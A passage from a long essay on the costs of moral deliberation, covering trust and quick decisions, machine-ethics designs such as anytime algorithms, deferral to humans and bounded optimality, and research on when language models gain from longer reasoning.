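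This result depends on several conditions. The average temptation must be no greater than the value of the relationship, and the highest temptation must exceed it. If an exceptional week were worth only 4 to Ruth, she would give him the lift whether she looked or not, and he would have no reason to mind her looking. Letting him down must also hurt him enough to outweigh the benefit he gets from the ordinary weeks. He must be able to tell whenever she looks, perhaps because she hesitates or asks how long the appointment will take. Even when all these conditions hold, the model has another stable outcome in which she always defects and he always leaves. *Cooperate without Looking in a Non-Repeated Game* (Hilbe, Hoffman and Nowak, 2015) captures the same intuition with a game that people play once, so repetition is not essential.

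The model is about people who check how much they themselves would lose by cooperating. Hoffman and colleagues say that voters want politicians to think carefully about how many people will die in a war, but not about how it will affect their own re-election. This distinction seems to excuse Ruth, who is thinking about sixty hungry families. But her neighbour misses his scan whether she abandons him for the families or for a day at the races. If she cares about strangers as much as about him, she will often be tempted to let him down to help them, and he may reasonably prefer a driver who never checks.

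### How people judge quick and slow decisions

In *How Quick Decisions Illuminate Moral Character*, Critcher, Inbar and Pizarro (2012) tested how the speed of a decision affects observers' judgments of character. In their first experiment, 119 people read about two men who each found a wallet full of cash. Justin decided quickly what to do, and Nate decided only after long deliberation. Some participants read that both men handed in the wallet without taking the money, and the others read that both kept the cash. The first group judged Justin's character to be better than Nate's, and the second judged it to be worse. Participants assumed that a quick decision was a more certain one, and this assumption statistically accounted for the difference in their judgments.

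The second experiment comes closer to Anscombe's concern. A wealthy man with a suspicious interest in a poor woman's son offers to triple her salary if she lets him adopt the boy. The 553 participants read that she accepted or refused after three seconds or three days. They judged her clearly more harshly for accepting quickly than for accepting slowly. They also rated her slightly higher for refusing quickly, though the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09). If most people believed that merely considering such an offer shows a corrupt mind, three days of consideration should have lowered her ratings much more.

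An earlier study by Philip Tetlock and colleagues found the pattern that Anscombe's view suggests. Participants judged a hospital director more harshly the longer he took to decide between saving a sick child and buying equipment, whichever he chose. Hoffman and colleagues cite this research in support of their model. But when Critcher and colleagues gave 181 students the story in which the director lets the child die, the students were more punitive if he had decided quickly. In another version, participants thought worse of a director who decided quickly to let the child die than of one who decided slowly, and slightly better of one who decided quickly to save him.

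These experiments suggest that people use speed as a clue to motive, and that a bad decision can look less bad when the person has struggled with it, but they don't show that the clue is reliable. Critcher and colleagues note that someone may decide quickly because he has misunderstood the situation, or slowly because its moral implications aren't obvious to him. They also limit their predictions to cases where observers can tell which choice is the moral one. Observers can't tell this when a dispatcher has two patients and one ambulance, so these results give her no reason to hurry for the sake of her reputation.

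### Whether these are only further costs

A consequentialist can reply that if calculating loses a friend's trust or damages a person's character, the agent should subtract those bad consequences like any others. The reply works well for trust. If Ruth's neighbour would end their arrangement because she looked, the loss of 5 belongs in C along with the time she spends.

But she can't redo this calculation each week. To know whether looking is worth the loss of trust that week, she would need to know how large the temptation is, and she can find that out only by looking. She has to weigh the loss of trust beforehand, when she chooses a policy, as the two-level theories recommend. The best policy for her may also be bad for other people. Hoffman and colleagues argue that a ban on considering certain trade-offs, such as the ban on euthanasia, can benefit those who advocate it by making them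 look trustworthy, while leaving society worse off. A consequentialist should therefore count both the trust that Ruth earns and the food that sixty families lose because she never checks.

The reply is less convincing against Williams. Suppose the husband has his extra thought instantly, saves his wife, and never tells her. The thought has no bad effects, but she could still reasonably wish that he hadn't needed it. A consequentialist may answer that it is best for people to love their spouses without consulting a theory, and that the husband can have this disposition even if the theory explains why it is good. He then saves her without the extra thought, but whether this satisfies Williams depends on whether he would give up the disposition if he found that another did slightly more good. If he would, his wife's place in his life still depends on what the theory recommends.

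Anscombe would reject the reply. If considering the execution of an innocent man is only finitely bad, a large enough benefit will outweigh that, and the agent should consider it. Treating it as infinitely bad prevents this, but that is the same as prohibiting it. When Anscombe read her paper to an audience, someone suggested a case in which a government must execute an innocent man or face a nuclear war. She answered that such stories assume only two courses are open, when nobody can know in advance what the possibilities will be. This is a good reason to distrust the example, but it doesn't help an official who has looked for other possibilities and found none. He has to decide whether to start weighing the execution against the war, and a consequentialist and Anscombe will give him opposite advice.

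## Machine designs that limit moral reasoning

A machine's designers must decide before it is switched on when it will make a moral calculation, whereas an official can wait until a case arises to decide whether to start weighing an innocent man's life against a war. The designers choose how far ahead the machine looks, which options it never evaluates, and what makes it stop.

### How the worry entered machine ethics

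Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser argued in *Prolegomena to any future artificial moral agent* (2000) that a machine judging acts by their consequences would need to look ahead without limit, since every consequence has further consequences. They concluded that moral perfection may be computationally unattainable. In an interview published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), Allen said the paper began with the question of whether anyone could compute Kant's theory or Bentham's. He added that most decisions allow so little time and information that "embodied dispositions" are an essential part of moral agency.

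A disposition, such as a readiness to help, produces an act without calculation. This fits Wallach and Allen's *Moral Machines* (2008), which suggests that sophisticated moral machines may need a hybrid design. One part would apply a moral theory that the designers had programmed, and another would learn from experience which acts deserve praise.

Brundage (2014), in *Limitations and risks of machine ethics*, cites computational limits, the nature of ethics and the complexity of the world as reasons why machine ethics cannot guarantee ethical behaviour, but allows that it may make such behaviour more likely in some situations. Kasenberg, in *The Chidi Anagonye Problem in Machine Ethics*, names the problem after a character whose exhaustive moral reasoning kept him from deciding in time to do any real good. A machine that traced the consequences of every possible act into the distant future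 would have the same problem.

These are good reasons not to calculate exhaustively, but a designer also needs a rule for when to stop. The simplest is a fixed *horizon*, a limit on how many steps ahead the machine calculates. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Pereira and colleagues, 2025) uses one in its example of Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin and could steal some from his neighbour Carla. If he waits, he has a 60 per cent chance of dying in each hour. If he steals, there is a 60 per cent chance that both live, a 30 per cent chance that exactly one of them dies, and a 10 per cent chance that both die. The horizon is two hours because Hal's regular delivery arrives then.

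If each death counts as −10, stealing is worth −5 on average and waiting for both hours is worth −8.4. If the designers also counted the theft itself as −2, stealing would be worth −7. A planner with a one-hour horizon would then value waiting at −6 and recommend it to Hal. With the two-hour horizon, it would recommend stealing at once. This case ends with the delivery, but most moral decisions have no natural end, so designers have to choose a horizon without knowing what happens after it.

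### Keeping a usable answer ready

An anytime algorithm always has an answer ready and tends to improve it with time, so it doesn't need a horizon fixed in advance. Thomas Dean and Mark Boddy introduced the term in 1988. Suppose a flood has stranded twelve households, the dispatch program has five boats, and each second of delay loses 0.1 lives. The program starts by assigning the boats to the first five callers, then looks for exchanges that would save more lives and keeps each improvement.

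| Seconds of computing | Average lives saved by the current plan, ignoring delay | Average lives saved after the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 1 | 6.0 | 5.9 |
| 2 | 7.0 | 6.8 |
| 4 | 7.5 | 7.1 |
| 8 | 7.7 | 6.9 |

If the service knows these averages from earlier floods, it can set the program to stop after four seconds. Without them, the program could check its progress at each time in the table and stop once the latest stretch of computing had gained less than it lost. It would then stop at eight seconds, which would save 0.2 fewer lives than stopping at four but 1.9 more than not computing at all.

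This design weakens the argument that an agent learns whether a calculation is worth doing only after doing it. That is still true of each short stretch of computing, but the agent no longer has to decide on the whole calculation at the start. If it wrongly continues, it loses only the time until its next check.

Some methods must be given a time limit at the start to produce anything useful. Stuart Russell and Shlomo Zilberstein showed in 1991 how to make them interruptible. The machine runs the method with a limit of one second, then two, four, eight and so on, keeping the latest answer. If someone interrupts it just before the eight-second run finishes, nearly 15 seconds have passed and it has the answer from the four-second run. After the first second, the latest answer always comes from a run whose limit was at least a quarter of the total time elapsed. The designer doesn't need to predict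 the deadline, but the machine may need to be up to four times as fast to do as well as one given the deadline at the start.

Anytime algorithms often fail by stopping on a plateau. If the program spent its first three seconds working out which roads were under water, its plan would not improve during that time, and a rule that stopped it after one second without progress would throw the work away. A moral calculation can also be unfair when it is incomplete. A program that considers households in the order they rang will usually neglect the last callers when someone interrupts it, and some of them may have rung late because they are deaf or don't speak the language. The average number of lives saved would not reveal this unfairness. Looking quickly at all twelve households before looking closely at any would reduce the problem.

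### Rules first and calculation for exceptions

Another common design gives the machine rules for familiar situations and lets it calculate only when no rule applies or two rules conflict. This builds a justified policy into the machine, so the machine never estimates whether a calculation is worth doing.

In *Assessing the Time Efficiency of Ethical Algorithms*, Stenseke and Balkenius tested how much computing such rules can save. They simulated ten situations, each with a set of possible actions, and gave every action a random whole-number value between −40 and +40. The algorithms learned an action's value only by trying it. Each algorithm made 300 decisions, and the researchers counted the steps it took before it stopped.

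The most thorough algorithm, ConsExplore, tries every untried action in a situation, then compares the recorded values and performs the best action. ConsExploit satisfices by performing the first action it finds with a known positive value. ConsExploreDeo begins like ConsExplore, but once it finds the best action, it saves a rule of the form "in situation X, do Y" and follows that rule whenever the situation recurs.

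All three stabilized after about 100 decisions. ConsExploit was much faster than ConsExplore but reached only satisfactory values. ConsExploreDeo reached the same optimal values as ConsExplore with a twentieth of the resources. Satisficing might give up some value. If a situation offers five actions, for example, the best has an average value of about 27, while the first positive one that ConsExploit finds averages about 20.

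The 95 per cent saving is less impressive than it looks, because ConsExplore wastes most of its computation. Once it has tried every action in a situation, its records for that situation never change, so any later comparison is known in advance to give the same result and have negative value. The experiment therefore shows that a machine should store an answer it is certain to need again, but not when it should reconsider one, because the ten situations recur unchanged, with the same values.

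Trying actions to learn their values also differs from moral computation because it collects new facts. An action worth −40 hurts someone the first time the algorithm tries it, and Stenseke and Balkenius recommend exploration only where no action has a devastating consequence. They add that in a real machine the ethical part may take a trivial amount of time. A self-driving car with specialised sensors and extensive training might decide quickly whom to protect in a collision, after using far more computing to learn to drive.

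In *How to build nice robots*, Stenseke (2025) writes that deciding when to rely on a rule and when to recalculate is still an unresolved problem for such hybrids. He argues that rules are quick only because something else makes up for the missing calculation. The designers may assume that what worked before will work again. Otherwise they need a large store of moral knowledge, or a complex process, such as learning, to produce the rules.

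These machines typically fail when they don't detect an exception to a rule. Suppose a care robot has the rule "bring each resident her tablets at eight", and one morning a resident is unusually drowsy. The tablets may be dangerous to her, but no rule conflicts with bringing them, so the robot never starts the calculation that would reveal the danger. A rule to calculate whenever anything was unusual would catch this case, but something is unusual most mornings, so the robot would be late with everyone's tablets.

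### Handing the decision to a person

A machine can also stop reasoning about a case by referring it to a person. It might do so whenever its estimates for two options are close, its rules conflict, or a mistake would be very serious. It has to estimate whether the person's decision is likely to be enough of an improvement to justify the wait, but it doesn't have to predict what that decision will be.

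*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, gives a formal reason for a machine to defer. A robot can carry out a plan, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether the plan goes ahead. Suppose switching off is worth 0, and the robot thinks the plan has a 0.6 chance of being worth 10 to the person and a 0.4 chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If the person knows whether the plan is good, she will allow it only if it is, so waiting is worth 6 on average. The reasoning is the same as in Good's theorem on free information, with the person's decision in place of an observation.

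The advantage shrinks if she makes mistakes. If she judges correctly with probability r, whichever kind of plan it is, waiting is worth 10r − 4, which is better than acting only when r is above 0.6. If the delay also loses 1 unit, r must be above 0.7. The robot needs a value for r to apply this test. For a purely moral question, it may have no way to get one, as with the charity's study. A person can still have the authority to decide in that case.

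When a program defers a moral decision to a person, that person has to do the computation, and people are slow. Suppose a dispatch program receives 200 calls an hour and refers 10 per cent of them to a supervisor who needs five minutes for each. Twenty cases arrive every hour and she can deal with twelve. After three hours 24 people are waiting, and the last will wait two hours for a decision. If she keeps up by approving the program's suggestions without reading them, her approval adds no judgement of her own.

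A machine that refers fewer cases to a supervisor avoids the queue, but it must choose which cases matter most. It also needs a default action while it waits for a reply. A drone should usually hold fire, but an ambulance program that did nothing until the supervisor answered might let both callers die.

### Letting the designer choose the program

Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian proposed in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that we judge a machine's whole program instead of its separate decisions. A program has *bounded optimality* if it does at least as well as any other program on the same machine in the same environment. If V(l, M, E) is the average value that program l achieves on machine M in environment E, the designer looks for

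l* = argmaxₗ V(l, M, E),

where l ranges over all the programs that M can run. An act is then acceptable if it comes from the best program, even if a better act was available in that case.

In the earlier rescue example, the crew can go to a house fire or an overturned coach, and the calculation is much more useful if the coach rolled down a slope. Suppose the reports always describe the ground, and finding this information takes 12 seconds. A program that always sends the crew to the fire saves 3.00 lives on average, and one that always does the full calculation first saves 3.06. A program that looks up the ground and calculates only if there is a slope saves 3.08. The designer installs the third program. It checks the ground before it calculates, but it never evaluates whether to check, because it just runs the next instruction.

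Russell and Subramanian constructed bounded-optimal programs for a simple class of machines, which they illustrated with automated mail sorting. A sorter has to read each address before the letter reaches the end of the belt, so a slower recognition method may be more accurate but is useless if it misses that deadline. They also defined a weaker property, *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program has this property if, on a machine that is faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well as the best program on the original machine in all sufficiently hard cases. Repeated runs, each with double the previous time limit, can achieve this even when the deadline is unknown.

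Bounded optimality stops the regress inside the machine, because the program never decides how to decide. But the definition only specifies what the best program would be, and designers still have to find it. There are more than 10³⁰ possible programs of just 100 bits, so designers can't test them all. They also need an accurate description of the environment and of how good each outcome is.

The designers therefore have to decide whether more work on the program would be worth the delay. They can judge this much better than the machine can. Suppose a national service receives 100 of these rescue calls a week and still uses the program that always sends the crew to the fire. Each week of further work on the third program delays its release and loses 8 lives. If the designers expect the week's work to save another 0.001 lives per call over the program's next 50,000 calls, it would save 50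 lives, and they should continue. If they expect only 0.0001, it would save 5, and they should release the program now.

Like anyone who sets a policy, these designers still estimate the value of a computation before they know its result, but they can apply one deliberation to thousands of cases. These designs typically fail when the world changes. If new cars make most accidents on flat ground as dangerous as those on slopes, a program that was optimal last year will skip calculations that would now save lives, and nothing in it will start a review.

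Selecting the program with the best average result can also hide a moral choice. A program may save the most lives overall by never calculating for remote villages, where doing so rarely changes the answer. Its designers have to decide whether that is fair, and they can't settle the question with a definition of V that counts only lives.

### Trading breadth against depth

*Bounded Morality*, a January 2026 workshop paper by Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, describes two ways a limited agent can simplify a moral question. It can reduce *breadth*, which is the number of separate individuals or groups it represents plus the number of links through which they affect one another. It can also reduce *depth*, which is the number of steps for which it traces the consequences.

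If b is breadth and H is depth, the burden of reasoning is

αb + βbHᵖ,

where α and β are positive constants and p is at least 1. The first term is for building the picture of who is affected, and the second is for tracing what happens to them. Suppose α, β and p are all 1 and the agent has a budget of 60 units. With a breadth of 5 it can look 11 steps ahead, with a breadth of 10 only 5 steps, and with a breadth of 20 only 2. The formula leaves out the work of comparing different sequences of acts. With two possible acts at each step, there are 2,048 sequences of 11 steps, so a real planner may face a much harsher limit.

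*Moral regret* is the value of the best course of action minus the value of the course the limited agent chooses. Kanwal and colleagues illustrate it with a model of an online network of five users. Two are extremists, two are moderates, and one is a connector through whom the extremists influence the moderates. A moderator can sanction either the extremists alone or both the extremists and the connector. A sanction reduces a user's polarisation at once but causes resentment, which fades slowly and spreads. The scores below measure polarisation and disagreement, with later steps counting for less, and higher scores are better.

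| How far the moderator looks | No sanctions | Sanction the extremists | Sanction the connector too |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | −0.765 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 steps | −1.304 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| Without limit | −1.348 | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead sanctions the connector too, because that quickly cuts off the extremists' influence. The connector's resentment then reaches the whole network. The moderator's regret is about 0.32, the difference between −0.634 and −0.955. Too little breadth leads to the same mistake. If the moderator treats the extremists and the connector as one group, it must sanction all of them or none, so it can't choose the best option no matter how far ahead it looks.

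These results come from a model with chosen numbers, so they show that the two errors are possible but not how common they are. The framework's rule for allocating the budget between breadth and depth also takes the true state of the world as an input, and Kanwal and colleagues assume that the agent knows how its acts will change that state. The budget doesn't include the work of applying the rule. To choose the depth with the least regret, an agent would apparently need to know the best course of action, which it lacks the resources to find.

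Part of this difficulty disappears when we only compare strategies. A strategy's regret is the ideal value minus the value it achieves, so the ideal value cancels when we subtract one regret from another. If the moderator had a third kind of sanction worth −0.2 that nobody had thought of, the regrets of the two known sanctions would rise to 0.434 and 0.755, but the difference would still be 0.321. Designers can therefore try two strategies on past cases and choose the one with better results without knowing how far either falls short of the ideal. They still have to judge the long-term results of both.

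The size of the gap between its options can also help a machine judge whether to look further. In the model, each step counts 90 per cent as much as the one before. After two steps, the broader sanction is ahead by 0.209, and all later steps have a combined weight of 8.1. The narrower sanction would overtake it if it did better by an average of more than about 0.026 a step from then on. The moderator can't easily rule that out, so it has a reason to continue. After ten steps, the narrower sanction is ahead by 0.134 and the remaining weight is about 3.5, so the broader sanction would have to do better by an average of more than 0.038 a step to regain the lead. If the moderator knows from other cases that differences this large don't last, it can stop.

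This test works because the model gives less weight to later steps. After 44 steps, everything still to come has less than 1 per cent of the total weight. The discount removes the need to look ahead without limit, but it treats the welfare of later people as less important, which many moral philosophers reject. The test also cannot detect options the agent has left out. A moderator that has merged the connector with the extremists never evaluates the missing option, so it has no gap to examine.

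Kanwal and colleagues suggest that familiar moral theories are strategies suited to different limits, though they call their descriptions of the theories caricatures. On their account, act utilitarianism uses limited resources for breadth, while *contractualism*, which judges an act by whether people could reasonably object to it, uses them for depth, with a few people's objections considered in detail. Duty-based ethics saves effort by excluding some acts. Virtue ethics relies on learned dispositions and has a depth of zero.

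The account may explain why people use different theories in different situations, but it doesn't explain all the disagreement between the theories. Suppose one policy gives two people 10 and 1 units of welfare, and another gives each of them 5. The first has the higher total, but the second is better for the worse-off person. An agent with unlimited computing power would still have to choose between those standards.

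### Approximating an agreement

In *Resource-rational contractualism* (2024), Sydney Levine, Nick Chater, Joshua Tenenbaum and Fiery Cushman propose that the ideal moral judgement is one that rational people would reach by bargaining, rather than one that maximises total welfare. Since people can't negotiate every interaction, they use quicker methods that usually lead to similar results, such as following rules or thinking about everyone's welfare. Levine and a larger group extended the idea to machines in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment* (2025), arguing that an AI system should have a set of such methods and trade effort against accuracy when it chooses among them.

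Suppose a care-home robot is carrying a resident's dinner and finds another resident's walking frame in its way. It could follow the rule "don't move people's belongings", simulate a bargain by estimating whether the owner would agree to have the frame moved half a metre for a minute, or find her and ask. Say the rule leads to a wrong decision 10 per cent of the time, the simulation 4 per cent and a real conversation 1 per cent, and the methods take 0, 1 and 10 units of effort. If a wrong decision is as bad as losing L units of effort, the expected losses are 0.1L, 0.04L + 1 and 0.01L + 10. The robot should follow the rule when L is below about 17, simulate the bargain when L is between 17 and 300, and ask the owner when L is higher.

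The best method depends on how much delay matters as well as on the stakes. If the robot is carrying an adrenaline injector to someone who can't breathe, the burden of finding the owner might rise from 10 units to 100. The robot should then rely on the simulated bargain until L reaches 3,300. Many emergencies combine high stakes with no time to negotiate.

The evidence for the theory comes mainly from experiments on moral judgement. In a 2020 study, Levine and colleagues described a lake where a new fishing hook would be harmless if a few people used it but would wipe out the fish if many did. Participants were more likely to condemn one person for using the hook when many others also wanted to use it, even though his catch alone would do no damage. They seem to have asked what would happen if everyone felt free to do the same, which is a quick substitute for negotiating a fishing agreement.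 A later study by Levine and colleagues found that people sometimes decide whether someone may break a rule by imagining what those affected would agree to, and that neither rules alone nor outcomes alone explained these judgements.

These experiments support the claim that people use several methods, including imagining an agreement. They don't show that people choose the method most worth the effort, and they can't show that a machine would. A person may imagine a bargain because she cares about fairness, without trying to approximate an ideal negotiation.

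Critics of contractualism have long questioned whether imagined agreements have moral authority. Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, so it can't bind anyone as a real promise does. If the robot moves the frame because its owner would have agreed, she can still complain that nobody asked her. A defender can reply that the imagined agreement is evidence of what is fair to her, but then fairness supports the decision and the agreement is only a way to find out what is fair.

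Real bargains also depend on power. A resident who relies on the home's staff may accept almost anything they suggest, and animals and future people can't bargain at all. The 2025 paper appeals to what people would endorse under the right conditions, which excludes agreements made under pressure. But somebody has to decide which conditions are right and who takes part, and the machine can't use the bargain to answer those moral questions.

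The theory also doesn't remove the need to estimate what further thought is worth. The robot chooses its method by the size of L, but it may have to think before it can tell how large L is. A late dinner seems to need only a rule or a quick guess at what the owner would accept. But if she is about to stand up and reaches for a frame that is no longer there, she may break her hip, and a robot that had judged the stakes to be low would have had no reason to ask her.

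## Whether language models can tell when more reasoning will help

The care-home robot has to judge quickly whether more thought would improve its decision. Researchers can measure how well such judgements work in language models, programs that generate text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many of these models write out intermediate reasoning before they answer, so a researcher can ask the same question twice, allow more reasoning the second time and compare the answers. According to Premise 3, an agent cannot know the result of a computation without performing it. It is an empirical question how much the model, or an observer, can still know in advance about whether the extra reasoning will help.

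### What determines how long a model reasons

A reasoning model stops reasoning when it generates a marker that separates its reasoning from its answer. Training determines how probable that marker is at each point. Developers usually have the model attempt many problems with known answers, then adjust it to make it more likely to produce the kinds of reasoning that led to correct answers. If long reasoning succeeds more often, the model learns to reason at length, without necessarily learning to estimate how much another hundred tokens would improve its answer.

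Users can also influence how long a model reasons. Some companies let them set a maximum number of tokens, some offer levels such as low, medium and high, and others only let them turn reasoning on or off. The setting may be a sentence in the prompt. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) reproduces the template for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which includes a line giving the reasoning effort as 75 on a scale from 1 to 100.

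These controls only loosely determine how much a model reasons. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) found that two models wrote almost equally long reasoning for arithmetic problems at low and high effort. It interprets the setting as an upper limit and holds that training largely determines how much of that limit a model uses on each question. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), several low-effort settings produced no reasoning on most calls, and Claude Haiku 4.5 typically used 639 tokens of a budget of about 8,000.

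### Predicting the benefit from the question

The type of question is a useful guide to whether more reasoning will help. *Post-Reasoning* (2026) summarises earlier findings that extra reasoning generally helps with algorithms, arithmetic, geometry, formal logic and strategic games, but does little for simple factual questions and sometimes makes the answers worse. A designer could therefore turn reasoning on for geometry problems and off for questions about capital cities.

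Predictions about individual questions are harder. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) used *probes*, small statistical models, to predict whether a language model would answer a question correctly. The probes made each prediction from numbers the model computes internally, read after it had received the question but before it had generated anything. The table gives results for GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with three reasoning levels, on three sets of maths problems. The last two columns show how often a predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

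| Reasoning level | Questions answered correctly | Probe | Predictor using only the question's words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 86.6% | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Medium | 91.4% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| High | 92.0% | 0.64 | 0.58 |

The model's internal state thus contains information about its chances of success that is not available from the wording alone. The simple probe became less accurate as the model reasoned more, but a more complex probe recovered most of the lost accuracy at the high reasoning level.

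Predicting whether a model will answer correctly is different from predicting how much it will gain from reasoning for longer. Suppose longer reasoning raises a model's chance of a correct answer from 98 to 99 per cent on one question, from 10 to 12 per cent on a second, and from 50 to 80 per cent on a third. Only the third gains much, but ranking the questions by chance of success would put it between the other two. Identifying it requires predicting the chance of success with both short and long reasoning, then taking the difference.

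Lugoloobi and colleagues built a program that makes this comparison. It chooses among five options: GPT-OSS-20B at each of its three reasoning levels, and two smaller models. For each option, it subtracts a multiple of the average price from the predicted chance of success. On a standard set of maths problems, it matched the 92 per cent accuracy of the high reasoning level at about 70 per cent lower cost. On thirty harder competition problems, it matched the best option at roughly a third lower cost. These results show that a prediction made before any reasoning can be good enough to act on, but they don't show how much of the reasoning was unnecessary, because some of the savings came from using smaller models.

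The models themselves make poor use of such information. Lugoloobi and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-20B wrote more on problems that students find hard, even when it could solve them reliably. In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 maths questions, with one token budget for the whole exam and a visible point value for each question. A sensible candidate would start with the questions that offer many points for little work, but the models mostly worked through the questions in order and ran short of tokens for the later ones. In the 20-question exams, the effort a question received had a correlation of −0.48 with its position and only 0.11 with its points.

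The models did spend more tokens on harder questions, but this relationship weakened from 0.33 in the shortest exams to 0.11 in the longest. Fan and colleagues conclude that the models responded to difficulty only once they were working on a question. When told to plan, the models spread their effort more evenly but did not direct it to the more valuable questions. The seven models tested were moderate-sized open-weight models and two preview versions of DeepSeek-V4, so the strongest current systems may do better.

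### Predicting the benefit part-way through

Once a model has started to reason, its partial work gives more evidence about whether to continue. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a probe to estimate the probability that each of a model's intermediate answers was correct. They stopped the reasoning when the estimate was high enough, which cut token use by 24 per cent without reducing performance. *The Zero-Step Thinking* (2025) describes two methods that need no probe. One interrupts the model for a trial answer and stops the reasoning if the model gives that answer a high probability. The other stops it when the model's probabilities are concentrated on a few answers. The paper's subtitle calls the decision made before any reasoning a "harder" version of the same problem.

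A model's estimate of the probability that its current answer is correct can show how much further reasoning could help. If the answer is 97 per cent likely to be right, more reasoning can raise the chance of success by at most 3 percentage points. This is the test based on the value of perfect information, and it can justify stopping without predicting what the model would write next. A low estimate is less informative, because a 30 per cent chance of being right could mean that more work would greatly improve the answer or that the problem is beyond the model.

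*Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports that probes could predict correctness from the first few reasoning tokens, even after the researchers balanced the sample for difficulty. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) warns that a probe may succeed just by recognising hard questions. When the researcher compared answers to different questions, internal states early in the reasoning predicted little beyond what a measure of question difficulty already did. They did help to distinguish correct from incorrect attempts at the same question. This is useful for deciding whether to abandon an attempt and start again, but less so for deciding which of several questions deserves more time.

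A stopping rule also needs a penalty for time. *Same Beliefs, Different Policies* (2026) treats stopping as a metareasoning decision in which each token carries a penalty, and a controller reads the model's internal states at each possible stopping point. The paper notes that a controller trained directly at one penalty level learns little from points it seldom reaches, even when researchers know whether the answers there were correct. An agent that habitually stops early has the same problem, because it rarely sees what longer thought would have achieved.

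### Training models to choose the length

In *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024) built the value of computation into training. The reward for a piece of reasoning was how much it raised the logarithm of the model's probability of giving the correct answer, minus a penalty for each token. Suppose the penalty is 0.01. Reasoning that raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9 raises the logarithm by about 2.2, so its reward is about 1.2 if it takes 100 tokens and −0.8 if it takes 300. The model produced four pieces of reasoning for each question, and the researchers trained the model on those with above-average rewards.

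They tested the method on science, common-sense, maths and logic questions, and compared it with STaR, an earlier method that trains a model on reasoning of any length, provided it led to correct answers.

| Model and method | Accuracy (rescaled) | Average tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, rational metareasoning | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
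| Llama-3.1-8B, rational metareasoning | 63.5% | 146 |

The confidence intervals for accuracy overlap, so we can safely conclude only that the models kept their accuracy while using 23 to 32 per cent fewer tokens. They also reasoned less on questions that they could answer correctly without reasoning, which suggests that they had learned to some extent when reasoning is needed, as well as how to reason more briefly. But the reward is a less direct test of whether to reason than it looks, because the model's initial probability of the correct answer is the same for all four pieces of reasoning and cancels when the researchers compare them. The training therefore favours efficient reasoning over wasteful reasoning, without comparing either with an immediate answer.

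Later methods do make that comparison. *AdaptThink* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to choose between reasoning and answering immediately, and reports better performance with much less computation. The models were small (1.5 and 7 billion parameters) and trained only on maths. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) studied models that answer questions about sound. With a penalty for overthinking, peak accuracy was 77.1 per cent with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning, compared with 76.5 per cent without the penalty.

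Cutting unnecessary reasoning often cuts some necessary reasoning too. *OptimalThinkingBench* (2025), which tests for both too much and too little reasoning, found that methods that reduce one typically make the other worse. A method that looks efficient on easy questions can therefore lead to worse answers on hard ones.

Better control can also mean more computing. *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026) had an agent explicitly choose what work to do next. Across four benchmarks and three frontier models, the agent outperformed agents without this step in every matched comparison at the main budget settings, and it used more of its budget than they did. The gain came partly from finding useful work to do in the remaining time.

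### When longer reasoning makes the answer worse

According to Good's theorem, an agent who revises her beliefs properly never expects to do worse by thinking more, provided the thinking takes no time or other resources. Language models don't always revise their beliefs properly. In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) told models, for example, that they had an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities, and asked how many fruits they had. Claude Opus 4 was almost always right with little or no reasoning. When the researchers asked for longer reasoning, its accuracy fell to between 85 and 90 per cent, and its reasoning kept returning to the irrelevant numbers. In another task, models predicting students' grades shifted from sensible factors to plausible but misleading ones as they reasoned. Giving them a few worked examples largely corrected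 this.

Gema and colleagues also let the models choose how long to reason, took five answers to each question and ranked them by length. On questions with five distractions, DeepSeek R1 got about 70 per cent of its shortest answers right and 30 per cent of its longest. This is weaker evidence that length does harm than the experiments that varied the requested length, because a model that is already confused may write more. The researchers designed the questions to expose such failures, and the same models stayed accurate on ordinary arithmetic tests when they reasoned for longer.

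Too much reasoning can also reduce accuracy on tasks where some reasoning helps. In one experiment in *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025), accuracy rose from 82.2 to 87.3 per cent as average reasoning grew from 385 to 1,100 tokens, then fell to 70.3 per cent at 15,980. The researchers produced the longer reasoning by repeatedly prompting the model to continue, so a model that stopped by itself might have avoided the decline. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) tracks when longer reasoning changes the outcome for better or worse, and finds that additional tokens become less useful and can become harmful.

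*Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) found that models often kept reasoning long after they could have given a correct answer. But the paper identified the best stopping point in hindsight, using the correct answer. A model without that answer can't tell as easily that it has finished, and the tokens that look wasted may include a check that would have caught a mistake in another case.

Reasoning that would improve a decision doesn't help if it finishes after the deadline. *Late but Valuable* (2026) tested Claude Haiku 5.5 on 1,200 artificial decisions. Ignoring the time taken, the model's choices fell short of the best decision by an average of 0.268 without reasoning and 0.057 with it. Higher effort settings brought little further improvement. The slowest 1 per cent of answers took at least 8.6 seconds at low effort and at least 14.2 seconds at high effort, so a dispatcher who had to act within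 ten seconds would not get some of the high-effort answers in time.

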